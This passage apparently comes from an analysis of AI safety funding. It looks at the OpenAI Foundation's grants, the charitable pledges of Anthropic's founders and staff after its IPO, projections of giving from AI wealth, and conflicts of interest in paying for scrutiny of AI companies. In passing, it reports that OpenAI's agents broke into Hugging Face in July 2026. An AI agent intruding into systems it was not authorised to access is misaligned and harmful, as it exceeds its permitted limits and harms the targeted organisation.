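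The amount for AI safety is much less clear. The resilience programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. If model safety received a quarter of the $130 million, it would get about $33 million. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 assumes that the foundation will approve many more resilience grants and that nearly all of them should count as AI safety funding. Both assumptions could be right, but nobody outside the foundation can check them until it publishes its list of grants.

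The OpenAI Foundation's past grants went mostly to causes other than AI safety. In 2024, according to Observer, it gave away $7.6 million, including $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 it granted about $41 million, of which $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations. In October 2026 it announced another $50 million for 163 organisations that provide local services, arts and journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

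The foundation is rich enough on paper to keep its promise. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the foundation's tax filing for 2025. The foundation began that year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with a stake worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. To pay the $25 billion, it will have to sell shares, borrow against them or get cash from OpenAI.

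The OpenAI Foundation has no obligation to spend its money quickly. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion on the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion, but it is not legally a private foundation. Its $1 billion goal is 0.6 percent of those assets.

### Anthropic's founders, staff and benefit fund

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. After a funding round in February 2026 valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion, assuming that each founder owned about 1.8 percent of the company.

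Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and the founders' pledge at $112 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The pledge's value had roughly tripled in nine months. The new figure implies that the founders together owned about 9 percent of the company, somewhat less than Transformer had assumed.

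WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the same day at $97.17. The founders' pledge was worth about $150 billion at the opening price and about $131 billion at the close. The paper loss of about $19 billion was ten times what all the donors on Manifund's list expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

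The founders have turned a small part of this wealth into cash. They sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO, which at $83 a share comes to about $1.9 billion. If they give away 80 percent of that, charities will receive roughly $1.5 billion before tax. No public schedule shows when they will give it or how much will go to AI safety.

Anthropic has separately promised 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, announced on 18 October. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued this pledge at $100 billion if the company reached a $2 trillion valuation. At the IPO price, the shares are worth $75 billion. The fund will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it can give money directly to people as well as to charities.

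Independent safety groups may receive little of the $75 billion. Anthropic says its AI safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving. It has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use. A forecast of AI safety funding that included the whole $75 billion would be far too high, even if the share price never fell.

Employees are a more likely source of grants for the field. Early hires could have the company match their donations three to one, so an employee who gave $1 million of shares directed $4 million in total. Anthropic says roughly half of its staff take part in donation matching. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports an estimate that the fund, staff pledges and matches could together provide $156 billion. The estimate apparently excludes the founders' pledge, since that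 pledge and the fund alone total $187 billion. If so, staff pledges and matches account for about $81 billion of it.

Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, an employee may put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants later. The donor gets the tax benefit immediately, but a charity may wait years for the money. Counting such gifts when the donor makes them would again confuse commitments with disbursements.

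### Berger's $40 billion a year

In September 2026, Alexander Berger told the news site Semafor that AI wealth would soon add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, explains that this is a modelled projection rather than a commitment, and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has now done so, but OpenAI was still raising money privately around the start of December.

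Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had reached a similar estimate in May, of at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Both estimates depend on the valuations of the same few companies, so they are not independent checks on each other. Berger also has some stake in the subject, since Coefficient Giving is expanding its service for advising very rich donors.

Coefficient Giving has not published the model, but a rough check is possible. The founders' pledge, the 5 percent fund, the apparent staff pledges and matches, and the OpenAI Foundation's assets at the end of 2025 total $435 billion. Yearly giving from this sum depends on how fast the donors spend it. The table also shows what AI safety would receive if it got 5 or 20 percent of the grants. Both percentages are guesses.

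| Share paid out each year | All giving | AI safety at 5 percent | AI safety at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 percent, the OpenAI Foundation's goal | $2.6 billion | $0.13 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 4 percent, Open Philanthropy's approximate pace in early 2023 | $17 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 9.2 percent, enough to reach $40 billion | $40 billion | $2.0 billion | $8.0 billion |

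Giving $40 billion a year is possible, but these donors would have to spend more than twice as fast as Open Philanthropy did, unless share prices rise or other people made rich by AI join in. They may well want to spend that fast, because many of them expect very powerful AI within a few years and so have less reason to save for the 2040s. However, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, warned that spending philanthropic money is hard, and Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers supports him.

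AI safety also has to compete with these donors' other causes, and charities working on global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same money. At least one Anthropic founder plans to donate to a federal savings programme for children, according to the US Treasury secretary. Even so, 5 percent of $40 billion would more than double AI safety's expected funding for 2026.

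People are already acting on the forecasts. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics at the non-profit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that if a cause will receive a lot of money next year, a donation made now is worth more than one made then. If benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, as Berger assumes, a rise in spending from $1.85 billion to $3.85 billion would roughly halve the value of the next dollar.

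This argument is fairly safe for someone deciding whether to donate this year or next, because an early donation pays for useful work even if the new money never comes. The argument is riskier for an organisation that hires 20 people because it expects new donors to pay them in 2028. Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants in 2026 partly because it expects those donors, so some grantees may be taking that risk without having made their own forecast.

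### Many donors, one kind of asset

In 2022 the field relied on one fortune tied to FTX and another that depended heavily on Meta. The new money would come from thousands of people. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and they won't all lose interest in AI safety at once or follow the same adviser. But they hold shares in the same company, so a fall in AI valuations would make most of them poorer at the same time.

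Having more donors helps little in that case, as a standard formula from finance shows. If *n* equally rich donors have fortunes that each typically swing by σ in a year, and the correlation between any two fortunes is ρ, their combined wealth typically swings by σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ten donors and a σ of 50 percent, the combined swing is 16 percent if their fortunes are uncorrelated, but 45 percent if the correlation is 0.8, which is nearly as bad as having one donor.

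Coefficient Giving still supplies more than half of the field's expected funding, and much of its wealth came from Facebook rather than a new AI company. This gives the field some protection against a fall in the value of AI companies. But Meta's value now also depends partly on AI, so the protection could be weak if such a fall happens.

A fall is a serious possibility. The Nasdaq had dropped more than 11 percent between early October and Anthropic's listing, as investors worried about an AI bubble. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), although it expected its revenue to triple in 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20 percent below its internal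 projections for the quarter.

OpenAI had hoped to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but was now seeking $1.25 trillion, according to *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, an article on the Macedonian business site Denar.mk. If the OpenAI Foundation still owns 26 percent, that change reduced the hoped-for value of its stake by $39 billion, more than the $25 billion it has pledged. The foundation would still be far richer than it was a year earlier, which is a good reason to track its payments more closely than its wealth.

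The comparison with FTX has limits. Anthropic sells a widely used product. Its prospectus reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier. Adjusted income leaves out some costs, and half-year accounts usually get a lighter check than annual ones. But a company listed in the United States must publish audited annual accounts, which makes a shortfall like FTX's harder to hide. Donors can also sell listed shares far more easily than private ones, once their restrictions on selling end.

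Grantees now face much less danger of having to give money back. Kaufman told Transformer that if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations from shares that employees had earned legitimately. This is convincing for gifts by individuals who remain solvent. The Public Benefit Fund might be different, because Anthropic will own it. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its estate might try to recover recent gifts under the same rules that FTX's estate used. Bankruptcy looks very unlikely for a company that has just raised $81 billion, but a grantee expecting a large payment from the fund would be wise to consult a lawyer.

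### Paying for scrutiny with AI shares

Besides the risk of falling share prices, a donor may hesitate to fund work that could make them fall. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, as one of its outside investigators. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming dependent on those companies' valuations. A downturn would leave less money to check a company's work when the company might be most tempted to cut corners.

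It will be hard to keep reviewers of Anthropic's safety claims financially independent of the company. Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has required outside reviewers of those claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that version of the policy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could still know that a harsh report would make its donors poorer.

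Some critics expect these donors to favour work that doesn't threaten their companies. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risks in ways that don't slow them down, which the critics see as convenient for someone at Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason. A refusal wouldn't prove this, since a funder with no stake in any AI company might also think her campaign a poor use of money. Transformer, which reported the dispute, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

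The donors have mixed interests. An Anthropic shareholder might gladly fund scrutiny of OpenAI, and might favour strict rules if Anthropic could meet them more easily than its rivals. Work that would slow the whole industry could still be underfunded. But Jaan Tallinn uses SFF to fund efforts to restrict AI, so groups with such aims have had at least one large donor.

#### What funders have done about it

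Coefficient Giving's main safeguard is to donate its shares in AI and biosecurity companies, by default, to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The foundation describes a grant made under this arrangement in August 2026 as the largest it has ever received from Coefficient Giving. If a policy that Coefficient Giving's grantees support makes one of those companies less valuable, the foundation, not Coefficient Giving, loses money.

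This rule covers only the companies that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures invest in. If Anthropic does well, Moskovitz and Tuna will still have more to give from their earlier stake in it, which a non-profit now holds. The rule also doesn't stop Coefficient Giving from advising donors who work at AI companies or accepting money from them.

The Astralis Foundation addresses that problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It also refuses money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. No single donor dominates its pooled fund. This policy does not clearly cover outside investors in AI companies, who could have as much to lose from a critical report as an employee.

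Astralis expects to supply only about 5 percent of the field's funding in 2026. To stay independent, it can't accept donations from the people whose wealth is growing fastest. A group that wants to criticise Anthropic could seek funding from Astralis if its work fits the foundation's focus on Europe and Asia, but Astralis has far too little money to support every group that may one day need a funder without ties to the AI companies.
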